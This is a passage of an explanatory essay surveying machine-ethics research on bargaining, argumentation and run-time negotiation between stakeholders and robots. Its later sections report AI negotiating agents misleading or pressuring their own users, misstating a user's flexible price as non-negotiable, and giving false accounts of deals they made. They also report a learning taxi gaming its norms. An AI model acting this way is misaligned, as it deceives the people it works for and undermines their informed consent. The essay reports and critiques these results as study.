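The best reply is that the hospital represents its patients. It cannot include thousands of them in the negotiation, and many future patients do not yet know that they will need treatment. The hospital also has reasons to protect them, since people may stop confiding in physicians who disclose their secrets. But it has its own interests too, such as good relations with the government, and patients have not chosen it to negotiate for them.

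The hospital can also waive only the duties that physicians owe to it. If a physician owes the patient a duty not to disclose her records, a deal between the hospital and the agency does not remove that duty. Nova can represent a norm owed to a patient, but the norms in the experiment involved only the hospital and the agency.

A patients' representative could join as a third party, in line with the 2020 agenda, in which Murukannaiah and colleagues count patients as stakeholders. Under the multi-party protocol, the representative would have a veto. This would protect patients, but every added veto makes an agreement harder to reach. *MOPaC* (2022) avoids this problem with a protocol in which only some of the parties need to agree. That would suit friends planning a trip, because anyone who dislikes the plan can stay at home, but it would not suit the hospital, because the agency could still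 read the records of patients whose representative had refused.

Leaving out a stakeholder matters more when that stakeholder has no other way to object. Sony was also absent when the players planned their attack, but it could intervene to protect its interests, and it rescued the monster before letting the players win the next day. Patients usually cannot intervene, and may never find out that an officer has read their records.

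### Power, honesty and the first offer

Even if everyone affected takes part, some may need a deal more than others. Fatima and colleagues call an agent that gains by waiting "strong" and one that loses by waiting "weak", and find that this difference and the deadline strongly influence the outcome. If the hospital will lose its public funding unless it settles this week, the agency can wait. Sanctions can also hide unequal power, because under the stability test of Boella and colleagues, an agent may comply with a norm it dislikes because it dislikes the penalty more.

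Because anyone may walk away from a negotiation, each party must expect the deal to be better than no deal, but that is a low standard when no deal would be a disaster. A patient who can get treatment only by giving up her privacy may be better off accepting, but we can still object to the choice she faced. Singh's tests for valid consent, which rule out coercion and domination, set a more suitable standard. Designers could at least add a reservation value to Nova, so that a party under time pressure would not concede below a minimum set in advance.

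Nova resists one form of dishonesty quite well. In Elessar, Frank could get his way by exaggerating how much he cared about pleasure. In Nova's hospital example, raising the weight of privacy from 0.7 to 0.9 doubles the score of every step but does not change the depth of any offer, so the hospital makes the same offers at the same times. The drawback is that honest differences in strength of feeling have no effect either, so a hospital that gives privacy a weight of 0.51 bargains exactly as hard as one that gives it 0.99.

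The parties can still mislead each other through their offers. The agency might demand permission to modify records, which it does not need, and then drop that demand in return for something it does need. Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues leave resistance to such manipulation for future work.

More openness might help. Aydoğan and colleagues cite an experiment by Dsouza and colleagues in which people reached more beneficial agreements when negotiators disclosed their private objectives, and they suggest that a Nova agent could explain which values it puts first. But a party that reveals its true goals to a dishonest opponent may be easier to exploit. The public goals in the game protocol offer limited protection, because a player who has announced a goal cannot later claim to want the opposite, but a player who lies consistently from the start will not be caught.

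Nova's choice of starting point favours extreme demands. Suppose the agency opens by asking for access only if there is a case, instead of unlimited access. The hospital's graph then starts from this request, and the ban is four steps away instead of five. After four minutes, the target depth is 4 × 1 ÷ 5 = 0.8, or about one step, so the hospital offers conditional access to one officer. If the agency had opened by demanding unlimited access, the hospital would by then have offered conditional access to the whole agency, which is a better result for the agency.

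Aydoğan and colleagues acknowledge that the first offer affects the agent's behaviour, but they mainly discuss how collaborative the agent seems. They say that an agent facing an extreme opening offer concedes slowly and looks less cooperative. It may appear that way to the other side, but the target depth still falls all the way to the extreme demand by the deadline.

One solution is to measure concessions from a fixed point, such as the norms already in force, regardless of the opening demands. Boella and colleagues do something similar when they require a new shared goal to give each agent something that no existing norm already secures. A fixed point would remove the reward for extreme opening demands, but it would favour whoever benefits from the existing norms. If the agency currently has no access, it has to offer the hospital something to get it, but if it already has full access,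 the hospital has to offer something for any privacy it regains, even if no patient ever agreed to the original arrangement.

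## Reaching moral agreement by argument

In bargaining, a party with weak reasons can still get its way just by refusing to compromise. Another approach is to compare the reasons themselves, without offers or concessions. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance, and a program turns them into arguments about the situation at hand and works out which arguments survive.

### Attack and defence

The usual method for this is abstract argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It ignores the content of the arguments and considers only which ones attack which. Alcaraz gives an example about a driverless taxi, which we can reduce to three arguments:

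- N: vehicles must not stop on the road.
- T: this vehicle is a taxi, and taxis may stop to pick up passengers.
- P: there is a free parking spot nearby, so the taxi doesn't need an exception.

T attacks N, and P attacks T. Nothing attacks P, so we accept it and reject T. N then has no remaining attacker, so we accept it too. P *defends* N by attacking T.

A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if none of them attacks another. It is *admissible* if it also defends all its members. {N} is conflict-free but not admissible, because it doesn't defend N against T. {P, N} is admissible, and it is also a *preferred extension*, which is an admissible set that can't be enlarged without losing admissibility.

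Suppose the taxi company now objects that a passenger with heavy luggage can't walk to the parking spot, so that T attacks P as well. There are then two preferred extensions, {P, N} and {T}. Both positions are defensible, and the pattern of attacks doesn't favour either. A more cautious standard, the *grounded extension*, accepts only unattacked arguments and the arguments they defend. Here every argument is attacked, so it accepts none. The taxi still has to stop somewhere, so it needs a further rule to choose between the two positions.

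### Stakeholders as sets of norms

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, proposed an advisor for autonomous systems that works this way, named after the cricket who advises Pinocchio. Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, developed it in full. An "avatar" stands in for each stakeholder, because no manufacturer or regulator can answer questions from every device in real time. The avatar is a set of norms of three types:

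- A *regulative* norm creates an obligation when its condition holds.
- A *constitutive* norm classifies a situation, for instance by making a signature count as a contract.
- A *permissive* norm creates an exception to an obligation.

The main example in the 2023 paper is a smart speaker whose recordings reveal a possible grave danger to society. The manufacturer is on the Norwegian company register. Three stakeholders supply six norms.

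| Label | Supplied by | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal system | A manufacturer's device must comply with the law |
| GDPR | Legal system | A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation |
| Privacy | Household | A device that collects user data must protect its users' privacy |
| Report | Household | A device that finds a grave threat must report it |
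| Collect | Manufacturer | A device that finds a grave threat must collect data without users' permission |
| Business | Manufacturer | Registration in Norway counts as doing business there |

The designers also list which conclusions conflict. Privacy and Law attack each other, as do Privacy and Collect, and GDPR and Collect. Collect also attacks Law, and Privacy attacks Report, but these two attacks go only one way.

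### From the facts to a recommendation

If the facts trigger no norm, the device carries on as usual. Otherwise, the advisor works through up to four levels and can stop at the first one that leaves no conflicting obligations.

1. *Each stakeholder alone.* The legal system's norms support Law, and the manufacturer's support Collect. The household's norms support Privacy, which defeats Report. All three results conflict with one another.
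2. *All arguments together.* There are two preferred extensions. One requires the speaker to collect data and report the threat, and the other requires it to protect privacy. Law is in neither, because the only argument that could defend it against Collect is Privacy, which also attacks it.
3. *All norms together.* An argument can now combine norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm establishes that it does business in Norway, and the legal system's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. Neither stakeholder's norms implied this alone. The new argument defends Law against Collect, so there are now three options: Law, Report and GDPR; Collect and Report; or Privacy and GDPR.
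4. *Priorities between stakeholders.* The advisor applies rules of its own. If a device collects data, the legal system outranks the manufacturer. If there is a threat, the legal system also outranks the household. If there is no threat, the household outranks the legal system.

The first two of these rules apply to the speaker. A lower-ranked argument can no longer attack a higher-ranked one, and if the attack was one-way, it is reversed, so Law now attacks Collect. Nothing attacks Law or GDPR any more. Law defeats Privacy, so Report is accepted. The advisor tells the speaker to comply with the law and the GDPR, and to report the threat.

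The priorities are conclusions of arguments, so the advisor has to avoid circular reasoning. It accepts a set of arguments only if the set is still acceptable after the priorities concluded in that set have changed the attacks.

The recommendation is odd because the speaker must follow a data protection regulation but need not protect its users' privacy. This happens because the designers listed privacy as conflicting with the law in general but not with the GDPR. Their list of conflicts is as much a moral judgement as any of the norms, and all the stakeholders have to share it.

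### Changing one norm or priority

The first and last rows of the next table are results from the 2023 paper. The middle two apply its definitions to other cases.

| Change | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| None | Law, Report, GDPR |
| There is no threat | Privacy, GDPR |
| The household outranks the legal system during a threat | Privacy, GDPR |
| A permission not to protect privacy replaces the GDPR norm | Law, Report |

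In the third row, the speaker does not report the threat, even though the household now ranks highest and had asked for threats to be reported. The household also asked for privacy, and the one-way attack in the list of conflicts gives privacy priority over reporting.

The last row resolves the conflict at level 3, without priorities between stakeholders. Because permissions express exceptions, they always outrank obligations. This makes sense within one body of law, but here the legal system's permission cancels a duty the household wrote. Any stakeholder could gain the same advantage by phrasing its norm as a permission.

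It is hard to see why Liao and colleagues also have this permission defeat Collect, since permission not to protect privacy is hardly a reason against collecting data without consent. If it defeated only Privacy, the speaker would have to collect data and report the threat, and Law would drop out.

The advisor's method of ranking arguments with several sources can also penalise stakeholders for disclosing their norms. When it compares two arguments, it ignores the stakeholders they share. GDPR depends on norms from both the legal system and the manufacturer, while Collect depends only on the manufacturer's. Collect therefore can't outrank GDPR, even under a rule that puts the manufacturer above the legal system. If that rule replaced the original one, the speaker would still get the recommendation in the first row. But if the manufacturer had left out its norm about Norwegian registration,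 there would be no GDPR argument, and the speaker would have to collect data without permission. Alcaraz warns that stakeholders may disclose very little to such a system, because others can use what they reveal against them.

### Argument compared with bargaining

Bargaining is better than argument at creating new norms. Nova, for example, arrived at one that neither the hospital nor the agency had initially proposed. The Jiminy advisor can combine norms into new arguments, but it can recommend only obligations that a stakeholder has already written. The speaker might do best to report the threat and delete everything else it recorded, but the advisor can't recommend this unless a stakeholder wrote it as an obligation beforehand.

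The advisor gives a better account of reasons than a record of offers and counteroffers, which shows what each side conceded but not why. It can explain that Law defeated Privacy, and that Privacy could not defeat Law because the legal system takes priority during a threat. It can also identify who supplied each norm. But a Jiminy norm doesn't specify to whom a duty is owed, so the explanation doesn't settle who may hold the manufacturer accountable.

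A bargainer can usually walk away from a deadlock and leave things as they are, but a device can't, because staying silent about a threat is also a choice. If conflicts remain after level 4, Liao and colleagues suggest either letting the device choose freely or giving it the obligations from a largest group of non-conflicting extensions. They call the second option more biased and leave the choice between the two to the application. Letting the device choose freely removes moral guidance in the cases where the stakeholders disagree most.

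Deadlocks can also come from disputes about the facts. A priority rule might apply only in life-threatening situations, which gives one stakeholder a reason to classify a situation as life-threatening and another a reason to deny it. Liao and colleagues do not let a stakeholder win such a dispute with the priority that its own classification would trigger. But if the two classifications attack each other, both survive and the deadlock may remain.

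### Acceptable to all, fair to all?

Elessar looks for a fair choice among its users, and by that standard the Jiminy advisor is open to objection, because an outcome that everyone accepts may still be unfair to some of them. People may accept an outcome because they have run out of counterarguments, or because nobody wrote a norm that expresses their complaint.

The objection is stronger than it first appears, because "acceptable" here describes sets of arguments, and the stakeholders don't accept the advisor's recommendations in the ordinary sense. The manufacturer gets nothing it asked for and can't veto the result, whereas in Nova each side has to agree to it. This is only loosely a moral agreement, unless the stakeholders agreed to the procedure beforehand.

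The advisor also has no measure of how badly anyone loses, so it can't apply maximin. Counting satisfied demands would be a crude substitute, and it wouldn't help in this example, because each of the three options at level 3 satisfies one of the household's two demands and leaves either the manufacturer or the legal system with none satisfied. A stakeholder could also improve its count by splitting one demand into several.

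In the 2019 paper, Liao and colleagues list fair treatment of stakeholders as an open challenge. In their example, if the manufacturer and the legal system have to submit their norms first, a user who has seen those norms can write others that exploit them.

### Who writes the priority rules

The rule that the legal system outranks the household during a threat determines whether the speaker reports anything. Liao and colleagues assume the rules are given and say that where the rules come from depends on the domain.

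The 2019 version used a single ranking of values instead. Its example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The family and the manufacturer have arguments against calling the police, and the legal system has an argument for it. The ranking, from most to least important, is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. Under the paper's "democratic" principle, one set of values beats another if it has, for each value in the other set, a value at least as important, and the reverse is not true. Legality alone wins, so the home calls the police although two of the three stakeholders object. If autonomy were ranked first, the home would not call them. The alternative "elitist" principle produces a tie, because both sets include health, the lowest value.

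In 2019, Liao and colleagues expected certification authorities to provide such rankings, and thought users could set their own for non-critical systems. By 2023 they had replaced the fixed ranking with priorities that vary by context, because stakeholders may not agree on a single ranking. This is more flexible, but someone still has to write the rule for each context. For sensitive applications, they suggest stopping at the earliest level that resolves the conflict, so that the advisor favours particular stakeholders only when necessary.

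It seems better to treat the priority rules as norms that also need the stakeholders' agreement. The stakeholders could negotiate these rules before deployment, when nobody yet knows which disputes will arise. That would bring back the problems of bargaining, including unequal power, but it would give those who lose a dispute a reason to accept the result.

### What has been built

Neither paper reports an implementation or a user study. In an extended abstract, also called *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues write that, apart from the engineering problems, the shortcomings of any such approach are still difficult to evaluate.

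The number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from one level to the next. For urgent decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest that the advisor keep improving its recommendation until a deadline. Alcaraz adds that the advisor judges actions before they happen and can't learn from their consequences, so it may avoid a small violation now but make a worse one unavoidable later.

Alcaraz built and tested π-NoCCHIO, a system adapted from Jiminy. Its avatars argue about whether an agent's last action violated a norm, rather than recommending actions, and the agent learns from their verdicts. If the argument over a norm ends undecided, a fixed ranking of the stakeholders breaks the tie. The avatars aren't needed after training, so the stakeholders' norms can stay private. Computing the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments took about 6 milliseconds, but finding preferred extensions,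 which the speaker example uses, is generally harder.

In the tests, a simulated taxi moved around a small grid under three norms, with avatars for the taxi company and law enforcement. After two million learning steps, it scored 77 out of a possible 79 without violating any norm. One norm banned speeding except when a taxi was running late with a passenger in the evening. In a version where waiting for the passenger carried no penalty, the taxi learned to wait until evening so that it could speed legally. Every verdict it received was correct under the avatars' arguments, but the taxi company and law enforcement would presumably not have wanted this behaviour.

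The University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics* describes a follow-up project that runs from 2025 to 2028. The university's *Organization* describes plans to carry out case studies, use language models to extract norms, and have avatars try to persuade one another in dialogue. The university's *Publications* page for the project lists only the 2023 paper. A useful first study would show the speaker's recommendation to real households and ask whether they would make the avatar's arguments themselves.

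## Negotiating ethics while systems are running

Norms and priority rules agreed in advance still leave some disputes open. For example, two robots at an airport are pushing Alice and Bob in wheelchairs, and the lift has room for only one chair and its robot. Alice has injured her leg and Bob is elderly. A norm that people in need go first doesn't settle who takes the lift, because both are in need. Bob's gate has also just changed and he may miss his flight, which nobody could have known when the airport wrote its rules.

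*RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) has the robots negotiate on the basis of whom each passenger would let go first. The airport could instead publish a table of points for age, injury and late flights, and send up whoever has more. This would settle every case except ties, but it would impose one view of who deserves priority on passengers who hold others.

### Hard and soft ethics

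*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. *Hard ethics* consists of constraints from law, regulation and safety requirements, which no party may trade away. *Soft ethics* covers the defensible options that remain within those constraints, where people may trade their preferences. For example, hard ethics rules out a robot wedging open a fire door to save its user time, while the choice of which passenger takes the lift first is a matter of soft ethics.

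A single value can have both negotiable and non-negotiable aspects. Silva Junior and colleagues classify privacy and autonomy as soft, but in their patient-monitoring example, the requirement to record only the vital signs that a patient has authorised comes partly from data-protection law. An agent may therefore negotiate over some aspects of the patient's privacy, but not over that requirement.

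A rule classed as hard ethics can still be wrong. Laws can be unjust, and designers may class a mere convention as hard. For example, if the airport robots fail to agree, they fall back on a default such as first come, first served. Memon and colleagues describe this as hard ethics, although people often give up their place in a queue.

### Many values, many parties and little time

In their February 2026 agenda, Autili and colleagues argue that designers should specify how a system learns people's preferences, updates them, detects conflicts and stays within the hard constraints, because its soft ethics cannot be settled once and for all. In their example of an environmental monitoring drone, more frequent flights produce better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on the people below. How much disturbance or intrusion is acceptable may depend on the season and the place.

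The agenda calls for negotiation that handles several values without reducing them to one score. It should also include people who are affected by the drone but have no part in operating it. But a drone that comes across a nesting bird may have only seconds to change course, which is too little time to consult residents, and the bird can't take part at all. Autili and colleagues leave open how to include such parties without making the system too slow to adapt.

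One option is to ask people in advance what they value and let software negotiate using their recorded answers, as the airport robots do. This meets the deadline, but people answer before the dispute exists, and anyone who recorded nothing is left out. All the difficulties of finding out what people value remain. Negotiating at run time does let the software apply those answers to facts that nobody knew when the answers were recorded, such as a gate change.

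### Two robots and one lift

In RobEthiChor, each passenger fills in a profile on an app, grading how willing they are to give precedence to people with a certain condition, such as being elderly. The grades can differ between places. Passengers also select the conditions that currently apply to them, and the robot adds facts such as the gate change.

The robots take turns making offers, as Nova's agents do, but the terms never change. Every offer proposes that the sender's user goes first, and each new one discloses one more of that user's conditions. The receiving robot judges both users by its own user's grades:

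utility = (sum of grades for the sender's disclosed conditions) − (sum of grades for its own user's conditions)

If the result is above 0, the robot accepts and its user waits. Otherwise it makes a counteroffer. A robot with nothing left to disclose keeps listening, and the robots give up when neither has anything to add.

Alice grades the elderly at 2, the injured at 3 and people in an emergency at 5. Bob's robot opens with his age. That gives 2 − 3 = −1, so Alice's robot refuses and replies with her injury, which Bob's robot refuses in turn. Bob's robot then adds the emergency. The result is now 2 + 5 − 3 = 4, and Alice's robot accepts. (The paper's own sum for the first offer uses 4 for the injury, which is Alice's grade for hospitals, but the outcome is the same.)

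Memon and colleagues tested the method on two real robots with 10 fictional users, running all 45 pairs four times in an airport scenario and four times in a hospital scenario. The robots agreed in 140 of 180 airport runs and 132 of 180 hospital runs, and took 0.67 seconds on average. Every outcome matched the one the researchers had worked out by hand from the same grades. This shows that the program applies its rule correctly, but not that real passengers would accept the results.

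The test included more detailed versions of Alice and Bob, in which she is also pregnant and he has health problems. The next table adds up their printed grades, counting her prenatal care and his age-related illness as medical needs.

| | Airport | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's conditions, by Alice's grades | 13 | 17 |
| Bob's conditions, by Alice's grades | 10 | 16 |
| Bob's conditions, by Bob's grades | 14 | 13 |
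| Alice's conditions, by Bob's grades | 9 | 14 |
| Outcome | No agreement | Alice goes first |

In the hospital, Alice wins by one point, but only after her robot discloses all five of her conditions (injury, pregnancy, prenatal care, emotional distress and stress in crowds). At the airport, both robots disclose everything and the default still decides the outcome. Memon and colleagues have the robots reveal conditions one at a time to protect privacy and delete them afterwards, but this gives little protection when the two sides are closely matched or cannot agree.

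The acceptance rule also favours users who care about nobody else. The formula allows grades of 0, and if a user gives 0 to every condition, his robot never accepts an offer, because 0 − 0 is not above 0. His grades don't make his own offers less likely to be accepted, since the other robot evaluates them using its own user's grades. He either goes first or gets the default, while a generous passenger may have to wait. He can also claim conditions he doesn't have, because an extra condition can only help him.

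Even if everyone is honest, Bob goes first if the other passenger is generous and waits if she isn't, though his age and his late flight are the same in both cases. The airport's table of points would at least treat him the same way every time. Negotiation seems more suitable where little is at stake and people have good reason to differ than where somebody's health depends on the result.

### One robot, two users

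*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, June 2026) adapts the method to a single robot that is helping one person when another interrupts. The robot takes both sides of the negotiation. In the paper's example, the robot is urgently taking Alice and her small child to a bathroom when Bob, an elderly man, asks for the pharmacy.

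The person who interrupts always makes the first offer, so the robot begins with Bob's age. Alice grades the elderly at 2, people with small children at 4 and urgency at 3. This gives 2 − (4 + 3) = −5, so her side refuses and replies that she has a child with her. Bob grades that at 5 and his own age at 4, so his side accepts and the robot continues to the bathroom.

Reichert and colleagues simulated 10 fictional users. They tested each of the 45 possible pairs twice, with each person interrupting once, and all 90 outcomes matched the answers they had worked out by hand. Decisions took about 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, including about one second to load the second user's data. Some emergencies require proof, such as a boarding pass, which makes lying harder.

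The printed acceptance rule has a flaw that the software presumably avoids. Under the rule, the receiving side quits once the round number reaches the number of conditions it could disclose. A person with only one condition would therefore quit at the first offer she did not like, without stating her case.

Under this rule, it can matter who interrupts whom, although Reichert and colleagues report that it never did. Suppose Alice's only condition is her child and Bob's is his age, and each is considerate enough to grade the other's condition higher. Whichever side receives the first offer accepts it, so the person who interrupts gets the robot.

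When there are more than two users, Reichert and colleagues suggest negotiating in pairs and combining the results. Suppose Ann is injured, Ben is elderly and Cem is late, and they grade the conditions as follows.

| | Injured (Ann) | Elderly (Ben) | Late (Cem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's grades | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben's grades | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cem's grades | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Ann gives way to Ben, Ben gives way to Cem, and Cem gives way to Ann. Every pair agrees, yet nobody can go first.

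### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind are not peculiar to one method. Suppose two or more people each rank three or more options. We want a rule that turns every possible combination of their rankings into one group ranking, without cycles like the one above. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
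- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

A method can avoid the theorem's result only by dropping one of its conditions. The pairwise robots consider two people at a time, so other options have no influence, but the results may not form a ranking. Elessar always produces a ranking, but deleting one of Frank's options could change the order of the other two.

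*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) proposes debate between language-model agents to deal with this limit. The paper's statement of the theorem omits the assumptions that there are at least three options and that the rule must handle every combination of rankings. The theorem needs both. With only two options, for example, majority voting meets all three conditions.

### A debate over hospital beds

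In the April 2026 experiments, two agents divided scarce resources, such as three intensive-care beds and two ventilators, among eight patients. After three rounds of debate, each agent submitted a final allocation. Agent A could look up texts on one ethical framework. Its partner was either agent B, which had no framework, or agent C, which had prompts or documents that favoured certain demographic groups over patients in greater medical need. There were 600 debates, one for each combination of 50 sets of patients, six frameworks and two partners. The agents ran on Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which newer models had long surpassed by then.

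Chaki and colleagues scored each allocation by the share of needed resources that every patient received. They used one measure for each framework:

- utilitarian: the total of these shares, weighted by each patient's chance of survival
- Rawlsian: the lowest share
- egalitarian: the Gini index
- libertarian: the variance
- prioritarian: the utilitarian total, with extra weight for disadvantaged patients
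- care ethics: the total, with extra weight for vulnerable patients

Variance is a strange choice for libertarianism, which concerns what people are entitled to rather than how equally they end up.

A more serious flaw is that the scoring counts any amount above zero as a need met, and the formulas allow fractions. Five of the eight patients in the paper's sample need intensive care. Giving each of them three fifths of a bed, and everyone a little of everything else they need, would produce a perfect score on all six measures. The agents evidently did not exploit this, but it means the formulas lack the conflict between frameworks that the experiment was meant to create.

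In the next table, the first three columns of figures show scores for agent A's final allocation after debates with agent B. The last column shows scores for agent C's final allocation after debates with A. A lower Gini index means more equality.

| Framework given to A | A: survival gain | A: Gini | A: worst-off patient | C: worst-off patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.170 | 0.268 | 0.504 | 0.233 |
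| Egalitarian | 5.107 | 0.264 | 0.673 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian | 4.938 | 0.302 | 0.668 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian | 5.541 | 0.227 | 0.743 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics | 5.395 | 0.131 | 0.703 | 0.185 |

Giving an agent a framework clearly changed its allocations, but often not in the expected way. The utilitarian agent did not achieve the highest survival gain, the egalitarian agent did not achieve the most equality, and the Rawlsian agent did less for the worst-off patient than three of the others. Chaki and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards prioritarianism whichever framework they are given.

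They also conclude that A moderated C's bias through argument. The table can't show this, because it includes no debates between C and an agent without a framework. It does show that C had some influence on A. Under all five frameworks, A's own allocation scored slightly worse on all three measures after A debated C than after it debated B.

The title's claim is not justified. Chaki and colleagues write in one place that deliberation "sidesteps" Arrow's impossibility result and in another that it "navigates rather than resolves" it. They say the agents' joint allocation can be fairer than either agent's own, but they scored only each agent's final allocation, not a joint one. Arrow's theorem also doesn't explain why the debates fell short, because it applies to rules that use only people's rankings, and these allocations have numerical scores that can be compared between patients. A program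 that maximised the lowest share would not contradict the theorem. The agents' difficulty was that people disagree about which measure to maximise, and the theorem doesn't settle that.

### When the user is present

Most tests of negotiating agents give the agent a description of its user and then no further input from the user. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (October 2026) compared this with negotiations in which a simulated user answered the agent's questions and had to approve the deal. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, such as agreeing on the price of a bicycle.

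| | User absent | User present |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presents a flexible preference as a fixed limit | 2.9% | 17.4% |
| Agent misleads or unduly pressures the other side, or goes outside the agreed terms | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Agent misleads or unduly pressures its own user | Not possible | 14.3% |

Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. Most of the increase came from games in which one side's gain is largely the other's loss, such as splitting $100. Earnings did not change significantly in the two games where both sides could gain by trading items they valued differently. Having a user present therefore seems to win an agent a larger share rather than improve the deal for everyone, and the advantage would presumably shrink if both users were present.

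The last row of the table is partly to be expected, because an agent can't mislead someone it has no way to talk to. The agent also learns the user's preferences differently in the two conditions, from its instructions if the user is absent and by asking if the user is present. Still, when the user replied to every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", agents misled or pressured that user in 8.6% of games. The payout gain disappeared, so the misconduct earned nothing. The most common offence against the other side was getting the facts of the negotiation wrong, which may be carelessness rather than deceit.

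### Does an agent act on the principle it states?

In one of Pan and colleagues' games, a user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". In another, an agent told its user it would make a counteroffer, but accepted the other side's proposal instead and then blamed "the system". Such behaviour was much more common in some models than in others, with Claude Haiku 4.5 misleading or pressuring its own user in 50% of games and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6%.

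The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which models that score well on tests of moral judgement can act destructively when they work as agents and face conflicting goals or social pressure. The hospital debates also suggest such a gap, since the agent with Rawls's principle did not do the best for the worst-off.

These failures may have different causes. Finding the allocation with the highest minimum is a calculation, and a model may be bad at it. An ordinary program could do it once the model or a person had stated the aim. An agent that calls a flexible price non-negotiable is making a false statement about its user, and better arithmetic would not prevent that. In either case, a principle that an agent states during a negotiation is weak evidence of what it will do, and the other side has good reason to ask for something it can check.

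### Checking each message

Run-time enforcement can override a robot's plan, and a similar program can check the messages between two negotiating agents. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (August 2026) wrote protocols as rules that software can check. For example, turns must follow in order, nobody may move the deadline, and no bidder may see another's bid before the auction closes. The checker sends back any message that breaks a rule. If a message is merely suspicious, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one, the checker delivers it with a warning.

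The experiment used two Llama models, with 30 trials per condition. Two agents, each preferring a different good, divided 200 units of two goods. If each took all of the good it preferred, they would reach 100% of the possible value, while an even split would reach 75%.

| | Free conversation | Protocol | Protocol with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1: share of value | 75.3% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
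| Llama 3.1: standard deviation | 10.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout: share of value | 76.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout: standard deviation | 9.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 |

These figures cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, which all of those with a protocol did, as did most of those without one. Albayaydh and Zhao stress that checking made the results less variable for both models. That seems right for Llama 3.1, but the drop for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be chance. Following the rules did not lead the agents to the best trade, and Llama 3.1 stayed close to an even split.

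Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody can gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them. Llama 4 Scout's top bidder, who valued the item at 90, bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1's did so once. The auction guarantees that lying brings no advantage, not that bidders will be honest, so these bids don't support Albayaydh and Zhao's conclusion that the guarantee held for only one model. Llama 3.1's top bidder still won every time with bids of 75 to 100, and it gained nothing by misstating its value because the amount of a winning bid doesn't affect the price.

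A checker with access only to messages can't determine whether a bid is sincere, because it has no record of what the item is worth to the bidder. For the same reason, it would have let through the false claim that a price was non-negotiable. It could catch such claims if agents had to attach the user's approval to every "final" limit. A third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this partly to their own set-up, so the result reveals little about negotiations among many parties.

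### Who answers for the bargain?

Autili and colleagues want systems to record the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each decision, so that regulators and stakeholders can inspect them later. Silva Junior and colleagues would have people settle the conflicts that a system can't resolve, and would record their reasons too. The robots, however, delete the offers to protect users' privacy. If Bob misses his flight and complains, nobody may be able to establish which conditions Alice's robot disclosed or whether it applied her grades correctly. An airport could keep a sealed record for a few weeks, but that record would list passengers' illnesses.

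A record would also leave open who has to explain the decision. Chopra and Singh define accountability as requiring someone with the standing to ask for an explanation. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), which trains language models to resolve value conflicts by negotiating, urges that human stakeholders remain responsible for final decisions. This is easier to arrange when there is a week to agree a contract than when a lift will arrive in ten seconds.

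When there is time, the people affected can approve the result themselves. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a confidential model that mediates between two real parties and proposes a deal that becomes binding only if both accept. But approval means little if the agent has misinformed its user. In Pan and colleagues' games, users had to consent to the final deal, yet agents gave them false or incomplete reports in 13% of games. Consent based on such reports would not meet Singh's requirement that the person be correctly informed.

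It seems reasonable to divide responsibility in the lift case. Passengers can answer for the conditions they claim, the manufacturer for whether the robot applies their grades correctly, and the airport for the list of conditions, the default and the decision to use negotiation at all. None of the systems described here includes a norm for what anyone owes the passenger who has to wait. Bob can complain about the result, but nobody has a duty to answer him until the airport commits to something, such as an explanation and a seat on the next flight.
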